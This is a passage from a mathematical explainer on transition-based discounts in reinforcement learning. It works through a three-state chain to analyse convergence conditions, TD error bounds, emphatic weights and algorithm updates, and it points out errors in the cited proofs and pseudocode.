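Let $r_\pi(s)$ be the expected reward on the next step from $s$. In the Bellman equation, the reward terms add up to $r_\pi(s)$, and the factor in front of each $v(s')$ is an entry of this matrix. The equations for all states therefore become

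$$v_\pi=r_\pi+P_{\pi,\gamma}\,v_\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_\pi=(I-P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1}r_\pi$$

provided that the inverse exists. For the policy that goes right three times out of four, the ordinary and discounted matrices are

$$P_\pi=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\[2pt]\tfrac14&0&\tfrac34\\[2pt]\tfrac34&\tfrac14&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\pi,\gamma}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\[2pt]\tfrac14&0&\tfrac34\\[2pt]0&\tfrac14&0\end{pmatrix}$$

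Every row of $P_\pi$ sums to 1, but the last row of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ sums to only 1/4. If we read the discount as a chance of continuing, the missing 3/4 is the chance that the episode ends on the next step from $s_3$. An entry of the $k$-th power of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is then the probability that the task is still running after $k$ steps and the agent is in $s'$. Adding up all the powers gives the expected number of visits to each state before the end:

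$$(I-P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1}=I+P_{\pi,\gamma}+P_{\pi,\gamma}^2+\cdots$$

From $s_1$, the agent makes on average 1.93 visits to $s_1$, 1.78 to $s_2$ and 1.33 to $s_3$. These add up to 5.04, and each visit gives a reward of −1, so $v(s_1)$ is −5.04.

### What replaces "a discount below 1"

The sum of powers converges exactly when the spectral radius of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For a constant discount, the spectral radius is $\gamma$. In the chain it is about 0.69, although two of the rows sum to 1, because the discount at the exit takes more than one step to affect the other states. After three steps, the chance that the task is still running is 58% from $s_1$, 44% from $s_2$ and 11% from $s_3$, so applying the Bellman equation three times shrinks any error by at least 42%.

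White's general condition for a unique solution is weak. If the chain is irreducible, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under the policy, one transition with a discount below 1 is enough, as long as the policy takes it with positive probability.

The proof compares $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ with $P_\pi$. Because the chain is irreducible, its stationary distribution $d$ is positive in every state. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the spectral radius $\rho$ of the non-negative matrix $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is itself an eigenvalue, and it has an eigenvector $x$ with no negative entries. No entry of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ exceeds the matching entry of $P_\pi$, so

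$$\rho\, d^\top x=d^\top P_{\pi,\gamma}\,x\;\le\; d^\top P_\pi\, x=d^\top x$$

and $\rho$ is at most 1. Suppose it were exactly 1. The two sides would be equal, and because every $d(s)$ is positive, $P_{\pi,\gamma}x$ and $P_\pi x$ would have to agree in every state. Both would equal $x$. In an irreducible chain, only constant vectors satisfy $P_\pi x=x$, so $x$ would be the same positive number everywhere. But the discounted transition makes one row of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ sum to less than 1, and in that row the two products differ. So $\rho$ must be below 1.

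White's proof of the lemma has a gap. It uses the inequality $x^\top P_\pi x \le x^\top x$, which is derived from a min-max formula that holds only for symmetric matrices, and transition matrices are rarely symmetric. The inequality fails in the chain, where $x=(11,10,9)$ gives $x^\top P_\pi x = 304.5$ and $x^\top x = 302$. The lemma is still true, as the comparison above shows.

Irreducibility is essential, but White's numbered assumptions don't require it. They require only a unique stationary distribution and a discounted transition with positive probability. Suppose an agent in the chain always goes left, and the move from $s_3$ to $s_2$ has a discount of 0.5. Both assumptions hold, since the agent eventually stays in $s_1$ forever and the discounted move has probability 1 in $s_3$. But the agent receives a reward of -1 on every step in $s_1$, so the Bellman equation there is $v(s_1)=-1+v(s_1)$,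 which has no solution. White's proof assumes an irreducible chain, which rules this case out.

For a finite environment, the exact requirement is that the agent can reach a discounted transition from every state. Other papers express this requirement differently. *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (Yu, Mahmood and Sutton, 2017) uses state-based discounts and assumes that the inverse exists. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) requires the product of the discounts along the agent's path to go to 0 with probability one. With finitely many states, both conditions are equivalent to a spectral radius below 1.

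In economics, *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) uses a similar condition, "eventual discounting", in place of the usual bound on every discount, and connects it to a spectral radius. The condition is more likely to fail when the discount is high on average, volatile or slow to change. In reinforcement learning, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also relies on eventual discounting and allows some discounts above 1.

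A simpler approach is to keep every discount below a fixed bound. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose a discount for each state. Their convergence results assume that no discount exceeds some $\beta<1$, so every update multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$. In the experiments, the network's discounts stay between 0.9 and 0.999, and a separate flag marks terminal states. The bound is reasonable for their method, but it excludes the undiscounted steps in the three-state chain.

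### When the agent also chooses the policy

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that looks for the best policy needs the optimality equation,

$$v_*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s,a,s')\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma(s,a,s')\,v_*(s')\,\big]$$

In the chain, its only finite solution is −3, −2 and −1, the values for always going right. But a policy that always goes left never ends the episode and has a value of minus infinity. White's conditions apply to one given policy, so they don't determine whether the other policies in the set have finite values.

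This matters for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation to an estimate. The standard convergence proof relies on each application being a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most a fixed factor below 1. If one estimate is 10 in every state of the chain and another is 20, one round changes them to 9 and 19, because going left from $s_3$ still looks better than leaving. The difference remains 10 in every state, so the operation is not a contraction however we measure distance. Value iteration still reaches the right answer here, taking 13 rounds from the estimate of 10.

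If the reward is 0 on every step, the optimality equation does not have a unique solution. The correct values are all 0, but an estimate of 5 in every state also satisfies the equation, as does any other positive constant. The equation still holds because the agent can always put off leaving by moving to another state with the same estimate.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition from the work of Bertsekas, which is that every policy must eventually end the episode. Let $w(s)$ be the largest expected number of steps to the end under any policy. If we divide the error in each state by $w(s)$ and take the maximum, each round of value iteration shrinks the result by a factor of at most

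$$1-\frac{1}{\max_s w(s)}$$

This works because every action uses up one step, so the expected number of steps still to come is at most $w(s)-1$.

Suppose, for example, that every move in the chain goes the wrong way with probability 1/4. Then even an agent that always tries to go left gets out after an average of 72 steps from $s_1$, 68 from $s_2$ and 52 from $s_3$. The factor is $1-1/72$, or about 0.986. With a constant discount of 0.9, every policy has an expected length of 10, so the formula correctly gives 0.9. *Contractive Models*, a chapter of a textbook on abstract dynamic programming, likewise treats discounted problems and episodic problems where every policy ends as special cases of one theory.

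The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) covers control with a discount that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, as in White's definition. It proves the standard results, including the existence of an optimal policy, when all the discounts share an upper bound below 1, and also under weaker conditions on spectral radii. A designer who wants to use discounts of exactly 1 for control should therefore check these weaker conditions for more than the agent's initial policy.

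### The λ operator

The Bellman equation looks one step ahead and then relies on the estimate for the next state. TD learning with a trace parameter $\lambda$ looks further ahead. After each step, it gives a weight of $1-\lambda$ to the current estimate and a weight of $\lambda$ to continuing with the observed rewards. White extends this to transition-based discounts. For a constant $\lambda$, the expected target is

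$$T^{(\lambda)}v=(I-\lambda P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1}r_\pi+P_\pi^\lambda v,\qquad P_\pi^\lambda=(1-\lambda)(I-\lambda P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1}P_{\pi,\gamma}$$

For the policy "always go right" and $\lambda=1/2$, the target for $s_1$ is $-1.75+0.5\,v(s_2)+0.25\,v(s_3)$. The constant comes from three rewards of −1 with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Substituting the correct values, $v(s_2)=-2$ and $v(s_3)=-1$, gives −3, which is the correct value of $s_1$. At $\lambda=0$ the formula is the ordinary Bellman equation, and at $\lambda=1$ the matrix $P_\pi^\lambda$ is zero and the target is the full return.

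The true values satisfy $v=T^{(\lambda)}v$ for any $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $I-\lambda P_{\pi,\gamma}$ turns the equation back into $v=r_\pi+P_{\pi,\gamma}v$. So $\lambda$ matters only when the agent has to approximate the values, for example with weighted sums of a few features.

### The error bound

With features, TD learning settles on an estimate $\hat v$ that satisfies $\hat v=\Pi\,T^{(\lambda)}\hat v$. Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a value function with the nearest one that the features can represent. "Nearest" depends on how much each state counts. With a weight $D(s)$ for each state, the size of an error $e$ is

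$$\lVert e\rVert_D=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s D(s)\,e(s)^2}$$

For ordinary TD learning, the weights are the stationary distribution of the agent's policy.

White's bound uses the number $s_D$, the largest factor by which $P_\pi^\lambda$ can stretch a vector in this norm. The projection never increases distances in the same norm. Since $\hat v=\Pi T^{(\lambda)}\hat v$ and $v_\pi=T^{(\lambda)}v_\pi$, the distance between $\hat v$ and $\Pi v_\pi$ is at most $s_D$ times the distance between $\hat v$ and $v_\pi$. The triangle inequality then gives

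$$\lVert\hat v-v_\pi\rVert_D\le s_D\lVert\hat v-v_\pi\rVert_D+\lVert\Pi v_\pi-v_\pi\rVert_D$$

and if $s_D<1$, we can rearrange this to

$$\lVert\hat v-v_\pi\rVert_D\le\frac{1}{1-s_D}\,\lVert\Pi v_\pi-v_\pi\rVert_D$$

The last norm is the smallest error achievable with the features. For a constant discount, $s_D$ is at most $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, and the factor becomes $(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$, which matches Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor falls from 10 at $\lambda=0$ to 1.9 at $\lambda=0.9$.

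The factor can be reduced to $1/\sqrt{1-s_D^2}$. The features can represent $\hat v-\Pi v_\pi$, and $\Pi v_\pi-v_\pi$ is orthogonal to everything they can represent, so we can use Pythagoras' theorem instead of the triangle inequality. For $s_D=0.9$, this reduces the factor from 10 to 2.3.

The bound requires $s_D < 1$, meaning that a single application of $P_\pi^\lambda$ must shrink vectors in the norm determined by the agent's data. A spectral radius below 1 doesn't guarantee this, because it only ensures that repeated applications of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ eventually shrink vectors. According to White's Lemma 1, $s_D$ is below 1 when the norm is weighted by either the stationary distribution or emphatic weights.

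### A chain where the lemma fails

The policy "always go right" is a counterexample at $\lambda=0$. The agent cycles through the three states, so each has a weight of 1/3. The matrix $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ gives $s_1$ the value of $s_2$, gives $s_2$ the value of $s_3$, and gives $s_3$ a zero. For $v=(0,1,1)$,

$$P_{\pi,\gamma}\,v=(1,1,0),\qquad \lVert v\rVert_D=\lVert P_{\pi,\gamma}\,v\rVert_D=\sqrt{2/3}$$

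The vector has changed without changing size, so $s_D$ is 1 and the error bound is infinite. All of White's assumptions hold. The chain is finite and irreducible, its stationary distribution is unique, the exit has a discount of 0, and the interest is 1 in every state.

The problem does not depend on the cycle being regular. Suppose the agent in $s_1$ stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves as before. It then returns to $s_1$ at irregular intervals, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The vector $(0,0,1)$ becomes $(0,1,0)$, which again has the same size.

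The error in the proof is a step that turns one discounted transition into a discount on everything. White claims that for some $s<1$ and every non-negative $v$,

$$d^\top P_{\pi,\gamma}\,v\le s\,d^\top v$$

This would be true if the agent sometimes entered each state at a discount below 1. In the chain, however, it always enters $s_2$ from $s_1$ at a discount of 1. If $v$ is 1 in $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere, both $d^\top P_{\pi,\gamma}v$ and $d^\top v$ are 1/3. White doesn't seem to have published a correction.

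The damage is limited to $\lambda=0$. For larger values, $P_\pi^\lambda$ is a weighted average of the powers of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$:

$$P_\pi^\lambda=(1-\lambda)\big(P_{\pi,\gamma}+\lambda P_{\pi,\gamma}^2+\lambda^2P_{\pi,\gamma}^3+\cdots\big)$$

No power increases a vector's stationary norm, and high powers shrink towards zero because the spectral radius is below 1. So the average is a strict contraction for every constant $\lambda$ above 0 in an irreducible chain. For "always go right", $s_D$ is about 0.64 at $\lambda=1/2$. The exception, $\lambda=0$, is the simplest form of TD learning and one of the most common.

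Even at $\lambda=0$, the values in the chain are unique, and three rounds of the Bellman equation give them exactly from any starting estimate. TD learning with features is also stable on average. Sutton and colleagues show that this holds if $v^\top D(I-P_{\pi,\gamma})v$ is positive for every $v$ other than zero, provided that no feature is redundant. They check this by adding up rows and columns of the matrix, but for $s_2$ the total is exactly zero, so the test is inconclusive. Writing the expression as a sum of squares settles it:

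$$v^\top D(I-P_{\pi,\gamma})v=\tfrac16\big[v_1^2+(v_1-v_2)^2+(v_2-v_3)^2+v_3^2\big]$$

This can be zero only if all three values are zero. The same approach works for any irreducible chain with a discounted transition. Let $\gamma(s,s')$ be the average discount when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. In the stationary distribution,

$$v^\top D(I-P_{\pi,\gamma})v=\tfrac12\sum_{s,s'}d(s)P_\pi(s,s')\Big[\gamma(s,s')\big(v(s)-v(s')\big)^2+\big(1-\gamma(s,s')\big)\big(v(s)^2+v(s')^2\big)\Big]$$

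The sum is zero only if the values at the two ends of every transition are equal, and both are zero wherever there is any discounting. Since transitions connect all the states, every value is then zero. Expected TD updates at $\lambda=0$ are therefore stable in all these tasks, whether or not White's lemma holds.

An infinite bound doesn't mean the actual error is large either. Suppose the agent can only learn one number for all three states. The best choice is −2, the average of the true values, but TD learning settles on −3. At that estimate, the updates from $s_1$ and $s_2$ each push it down by 1, because the target is −4, and the update from $s_3$ pushes it up by 2, because the target is −1. The root-mean-square error is 1.29, compared with 0.82 for the best choice, so the true factor is 1.58.

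The error in this chain has a finite bound for every possible set of features. The sum of squares above is always at least 0.29 times $\lVert v\rVert_D^2$, and $I-P_{\pi,\gamma}$ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2. Céa's lemma, a standard argument for projected equations, then limits the error to $2/0.29$, or about 6.8, times the smallest possible error.

### Emphatic weights

The other set of weights in White's lemma comes from emphatic TD, a variant of TD learning that makes some updates larger than others. The weight of a state is

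$$m(s)=d(s)\,i(s)+\sum_{s'}m(s')\,P_\pi^\lambda(s',s)$$

where $i(s)$ is the interest in the state and $d$ is the stationary distribution of the policy that generates the data. A state counts for itself and also inherits weight from the states whose estimates depend on it.

In the "always go right" chain at $\lambda=0$ with an interest of 1 everywhere, $s_1$ gets 1/3, $s_2$ gets $1/3+1/3$, and $s_3$ gets $1/3+2/3$. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The squared stretch of a vector is now

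$$\frac{v_2^2+2v_3^2}{v_1^2+2v_2^2+3v_3^2}\le\frac23$$

so the norm is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.816, and the contraction is strict. Moving a value from $s_3$ to $s_2$ used to leave its size unchanged, but now it reduces it because $s_2$ has less weight.

| Policy in the chain ($\lambda=0$) | Weights | Norm | $1/(1-\text{norm})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | stationary | 1 | infinite |
| always right | emphatic | 0.816 | 5.4 |
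| right three times out of four | stationary | 0.914 | 11.7 |
| right three times out of four | emphatic | 0.846 | 6.5 |

The lemma does hold under stationary weights for the policy that sometimes goes left. The factors for the two kinds of weights aren't directly comparable, though, because each limits a different measure of error. Emphatic weights give a better guarantee in this chain partly because errors in $s_1$ count for less.

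*Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* (2015) had already proved the emphatic result for constant discounts. White's extension is sound if the interest is positive in every state. In general, the squared norm is at most 1 minus the smallest value of $d(s)i(s)/m(s)$. This bound equals 2/3 in the chain.

White also allows zero interest in some states if the features still determine the values there, but the proof has another gap in that case. Suppose only $s_1$ is of interest. Then $s_1$ has a weight of 1/3, which carries over unchanged to $s_2$ and $s_3$, so all three weights are equal and the norm is 1 again. White's condition restricts the values that the features can represent, but the error bound also involves the true values, which the features may be unable to represent. This gap affects tasks such as options, where the interest is 0 outside the initiation set.

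Emphatic weights help most in off-policy learning. Sutton and colleagues give an example with two states, a discount of 0.9 and rewards that are always zero. The agent moves left or right at random, so it spends half its time in each state, but it learns about a policy that always goes right and then stays in the right-hand state. The estimates for the two states are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the single number to learn.

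The correct answer is $\theta=0$, but ordinary TD learning makes $\theta$ grow without limit. Each update in the left-hand state raises $\theta$ because the next state seems worth twice as much, and the updates in the right-hand state are too weak to offset this. In the norm with equal weights, $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ stretches the vector $(0,1)$ by a factor of 1.27. The emphatic weights, 0.5 and 9.5, reflect how long the target policy would stay in each state. They reduce the norm of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ to 0.92, which makes the updates stable.

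### How large the factor is for the taxi

White calculated $s_D$ for a taxi that drives at random:

| $\lambda$ | Episodic taxi | Constant 0.99 | 1% of states, one path | 10% of states, one path | 1% of states, all paths | 10% of states, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.815 |
| 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.813 | 0.468 |
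| 0.99 | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.467 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

In the last four columns, White added terminations at random. "One path" means that at least one path from each of the given share of states reaches a termination within five steps, and "all paths" means that every path does.

At $\lambda=0$, the factor $1/(1-s_D)$ is about 91 for the episodic taxi and 100 for a taxi with a constant discount of 0.99, so the two barely differ. Hard and soft termination at the pickup give exactly the same $s_D$. This is plausible, since $s_D$ measures the worst case over all vectors, and a taxi that drives at random rarely picks anyone up.

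White concludes that raising $\lambda$ has a much stronger effect than adding terminations. That fits most of the table, but in the last column the factor at $\lambda=0$ is about 9.8, slightly better than the 10.3 that the ordinary episodic taxi gets at $\lambda=0.9$. Frequent terminations can therefore help a lot if the agent can't avoid them.

The taxi's discount is at most 0.99 on every transition, so $s_D$ can't exceed its value for a constant discount of 0.99. The table therefore doesn't test the lemma where it is weakest, on tasks with undiscounted steps such as the three-state chain.

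### When λ varies too

White also considers a trace parameter that depends on the transition. With stationary weights, the contraction can then fail even if the discount is constant. In an example that White credits to an anonymous reviewer, there are two states, and the agent moves to either with probability 1/2 on every step. The discount is 0.99, and $\lambda$ is 0.9 on entering $s_1$ but 0 on entering $s_2$. The matrix is

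$$P_\pi^\lambda=\begin{pmatrix}0.0893&0.8927\\0.0893&0.8927\end{pmatrix}$$

The targets depend almost entirely on the estimate for $s_2$, because the agent nearly always continues with the observed rewards when it enters $s_1$. An error of 1 in $s_2$ alone therefore becomes an error of 0.89 in both states. With equal weights, the operator's norm is about 1.27, so the operator is not a contraction in that norm.

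White's general upper bound for this norm is $s_{1-\lambda}/(1-s_\lambda)$, where $s_\lambda$ and $s_{1-\lambda}$ limit how much of an estimate passes through the $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ parts of the update. In the example, $s_\lambda=0.9\times0.99=0.891$ and $s_{1-\lambda}=0.99$. White gives the bound as 1.11, which can't be right because the actual norm is larger. The denominator should be $1-0.891=0.109$, not 0.891, which makes the bound about 9.08. The contraction still fails, because that follows from the matrix itself.

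The true values are still unique in this example. Each row of the matrix sums to 0.982, so every application of the operator shrinks the largest error by at least 1.8%. The problem arises only when the agent combines the operator with a projection under equal weights. The emphatic weights, about 5.5 for $s_1$ and 50 for $s_2$, bring the norm down to 0.98 because an error in $s_2$ already counts heavily before it spreads to $s_1$.

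## What changes in learning algorithms and environment software

A learning agent usually doesn't have access to the matrix $P_{\pi,\gamma}$. It updates its estimates from one transition at a time, each with a reward and a discount. For most algorithms, White replaces the constant $\gamma$ with the discount of the current transition, $\gamma_{t+1}=\gamma(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, so the algorithm needs no separate instructions for the end of an episode. But some algorithms use two discounts in the same step, and confusing them gives wrong values.

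### TD(λ) and the timing of the discount

With a trace parameter $\lambda$ above 0, TD learning uses each error to correct earlier states as well as the latest one. It keeps an eligibility trace $\mathbf{e}$, a vector that sets how strongly the current error changes each weight. With features $\mathbf{x}(s)$ and weights $\mathbf{w}$, the estimate for a state is $\hat v(s)=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}(s)$. For a step size $\alpha$, the update is

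$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+1}\,\hat v(s_{t+1})-\hat v(s_t)$$

$$\mathbf{e}_t=\gamma_t\,\lambda\,\mathbf{e}_{t-1}+\mathbf{x}(s_t),\qquad \mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}+\alpha\,\delta_t\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

The temporal-difference error uses $\gamma_{t+1}$, the discount of the transition the agent has just made, while the eligibility trace uses $\gamma_t$, the discount of the transition that brought the agent into $s_t$. The two are equal when the discount is constant.

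Take the three-state chain under "always go right", with one feature per state, $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda=0.9$ and initial values of 0. The first four steps are:

| Transition | Discount in the error | Trace | Error | $v(s_1)$ | $v(s_2)$ | $v(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\to s_2$ | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2\to s_3$ | 1 | (0.9, 1, 0) | −1 | −0.95 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $s_3\to s_1$ | 0 | (0.81, 0.9, 1) | −1 | −1.355 | −0.95 | −0.5 |
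| $s_1\to s_2$ | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.595 | −1.6525 | −0.95 | −0.5 |

On the third step, the zero discount removes $v(s_1)$ from the target, so the error for $s_3$ depends only on the reward. On the fourth step, it sets the old trace to zero, so the new trace contains only $s_1$. Episodic programs normally clear the trace with an explicit instruction, which White calls error-prone.

If a programmer uses $\gamma_{t+1}$ in both places, the exit clears the trace one step too early, and the error at $s_3$ does not update the values of $s_1$ and $s_2$. After one episode the values are −0.95, −0.5 and −0.5. On the next step, the trace still includes $s_3$, so an error from the second episode changes the value of $s_3$ from the first.

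In this chain the mistake does no lasting damage, because every error is 0 once the values are correct. It does more harm under the policy that goes right three times out of four. At the correct values, leaving $s_3$ by the exit gives an error of about 0.93 and going left gives about −2.78, which average to 0 because the exit is three times as likely. With the wrong timing, the exit cancels the trace just before its positive error is applied, so only the negative errors reach the earlier states. The agent would therefore push its estimates for those states below their correct values, even with a separate value for every state.

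### Q-learning and least squares

Q-learning has no trace, so only one symbol changes:

$$Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma(S,A,S')\max_a Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)\big]$$

At the exit of the chain, the program still looks up the best action value in $s_1$ but multiplies it by 0, which gives the correct target of −1. The program needs no terminal state, no values fixed at 0 and no inner loop.

Sarsa also no longer needs a special branch for terminal states. After the exit, the agent chooses an action in $s_1$ as on any other step, gives that action's value a weight of 0 in the update, and then takes the action as the first of the next episode.

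A simulated robot must still return to its starting position, but the code for this reset now belongs in the environment. The programmer therefore writes it once for each environment instead of once for each algorithm.

Least-squares TD finds the weights by solving a system of equations, $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{b}$, which the program builds up from the data:

$$\mathbf{A}\leftarrow\mathbf{A}+\mathbf{e}_t\big(\mathbf{x}(s_t)-\gamma_{t+1}\mathbf{x}(s_{t+1})\big)^\top,\qquad \mathbf{b}\leftarrow\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{e}_t\,r_{t+1}$$

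One episode of "always go right" with $\lambda=0$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\mathbf{w}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is −3, −2 and −1, which are the exact values. If the discount at the exit were 1, the last row would be $(-1,0,1)$. The three left-hand sides would then add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to −3, so no solution would exist.

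The same substitution works for newer methods. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) uses a transition-based discount in the return and the TD error, so its derivations apply to both episodic and continuing tasks.

### True-online TD without an episode loop

True-online TD(λ) is a refinement of TD(λ) that corrects for the changes its own updates make to the estimates along the way. Its 2014 authors, van Seijen and Sutton, wrote the pseudocode for episodic tasks, with special treatment of a stored value, $v_{\text{old}}$, at the start of each episode. White's version has a single loop that runs for as long as the agent interacts with its environment. On each pass, the program does the following:

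1. It computes the estimates $\hat v=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_t$ and $\hat v'=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_{t+1}$ and the error $\delta=r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+1}\hat v'-\hat v$.
2. It adds $\mathbf{x}_t$ to the trace $\mathbf{e}$.
3. It computes $c=\hat v-v_{\text{old}}$, the amount by which the last update changed the estimate for the current state, and changes the weights by $\alpha(\delta+c)\,\mathbf{e}-\alpha c\,\mathbf{x}_t$.
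4. It stores $\hat v'$ as $v_{\text{old}}$.
5. It replaces the trace with $\gamma_{t+1}\lambda_{t+1}\big(\mathbf{e}-\alpha(\mathbf{e}^\top\mathbf{x}_{t+1})\,\mathbf{x}_{t+1}\big)$.

The program multiplies the trace by the new discount only after using the trace, so it never has to store the discount from the previous step.

After an exit, $v_{\text{old}}$ is out of date, but this does not affect the update. The zero discount has cleared the trace, so the trace equals $\mathbf{x}_t$ after step 2. The two terms in step 3 then use the same vector, so $c$ cancels and the change is $\alpha\delta\,\mathbf{x}_t$.

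In the chain, the first episode again gives −1.355, −0.95 and −0.5. The program computed $v_{\text{old}}$ for $s_1$ just before the last update, so $v_{\text{old}}$ is −0.95 although the estimate is now −1.355. The first term in step 3 changes $v(s_1)$ by −0.5 and the second by +0.2025, for a total of −0.2975. Ordinary TD(λ) made the same change on its fourth step.

### How a zero discount resets emphatic TD

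The agent can't calculate the exact weights for emphatic TD without knowing the transition probabilities. Sutton and colleagues therefore estimate them with a running number that they call the follow-on trace:

$$F_t=\rho_{t-1}\,\gamma_t\,F_{t-1}+i(S_t)$$

Here $i(S_t)$ is the interest in the current state and $\rho_{t-1}$ is the probability of the last action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weight of the update is $\lambda\,i(S_t)+(1-\lambda)F_t$, which equals $F_t$ when $\lambda=0$.

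If $\gamma_t$ is 0, earlier states contribute nothing and $F_t$ equals the interest. In the always-right chain with an interest of 1 everywhere, $F$ therefore repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3. These values are the emphatic weights from the theory, up to a constant factor. Without the zero at the exit, $F$ would keep growing by 1 on every step.

In off-policy learning, the reset also limits how large the weights become. If the agent goes left or right at random but learns about "always go right", each move to the right has a ratio of 2, and the weights on a direct run are 1, 3 and 7. One more step without a reset would give 15. The target policy never moves left, so a move to the left has a ratio of 0, which also resets $F$.

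White's pseudocode for a least-squares version of emphatic TD uses the discount from the wrong time step. It multiplies $F$ by $\gamma_{t+1}$, the discount of the transition out of the current state, before adding the interest. In the always-right chain, this makes the weights 2, 3 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3 from the second episode on.

With one feature per state, this makes no difference at $\lambda=0$. It does matter if the agent can learn only one number $w$ for all three states. The errors for $s_1$ and $s_2$ are then always −1, and the error for $s_3$ is $-1-w$. The correct weights give $-1-2-3(1+w)=0$, so $w=-2$, which happens to be the average of the true values. The printed version gives $-2-3-(1+w)=0$, so $w=-6$, at least twice as far from 0 as any true value. Moving the discount to the last line of the loop, where the pseudocode already multiplies $F$ by the ratio $\rho$, fixes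 the mistake.

### Policy gradients and the product that has to restart

In an episodic task, a policy gradient method normally adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the value of the starting state. An action late in an episode affects that value only through discounted rewards, so its update needs a weight equal to the product of all earlier discounts:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\gamma_j\Big)\,G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)$$

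With a constant discount, the product is $\gamma^t$. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* includes this factor in its pseudocode for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. The pseudocode resets $t$ to 0 at the start of each episode.

An unbroken stream has no such restart. If the chain has a discount of 0.9 inside the episode and 0 at the exit, the products on the first six steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0, 0 and 0. Every later product is also 0, so the agent would learn from its first episode and ignore all the others.

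*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem with the follow-on trace, $F$. The interest is set to 1 on a step that follows a zero discount and to 0 on every other step. At the start of an episode, $F$ is therefore $0\cdot F+1=1$, and it shrinks with each discount until the next exit. In the example, the weights become 1, 0.9, 0.81, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the agent follows the policy it is learning about, the method is equivalent to an unbiased actor–critic method that Thomas proposed in 2014.

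This interest depends on how the agent entered the state, so White's function $i(s)$, which depends only on the state itself, cannot express it. In the chain, $s_1$ gets an interest of 1 after an exit but 0 after a move to the left. Graves and colleagues prove that the average interest in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there divided by the share of time the agent spends there, which is the exact correction needed. For the policy that goes right three times out of four, the agent spends 38% of its time in $s_1$ but starts an episode on 20% of its steps, so the average interest in $s_1$ is about 0.52.

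The rule works only if the stream of discounts contains zeros. In a continuing task with a constant discount of 0.99, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004, and learning practically stops. The same algorithm can instead use an interest of 1 on every step. It then optimises the values of all the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. When the agent follows its own policy, $F$ settles at 100. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018), the conference paper on which Graves and colleagues built, covered only this objective.

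The weights don't change which policy is best if the policy can choose the best action in every state independently, but they matter when several states look the same to the policy. Graves and colleagues give an example with three states, two of which look identical but need different actions. The behaviour policy visits one of these two states three times as often as the other. An earlier method that weights states only by these visits made a nearly optimal policy worse, because it gave too little weight to the rarer state. The method with emphatic weights improved the same policy. In larger tests, a version that learned the weights with a separate function did at least as well as the earlier method in every setting.

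Most programs avoid the vanishing product by leaving it out. According to *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020), practitioners usually drop $\gamma^t$ from the policy update but still discount the value estimates. Every step in every episode then has a weight of 1, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted objective. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) describes several corrections. One restores $\gamma^t$ within each episode, and another replaces it with a state-dependent correction, which has lower variance but requires the agent to learn an additional model.

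### Time limits are not endings

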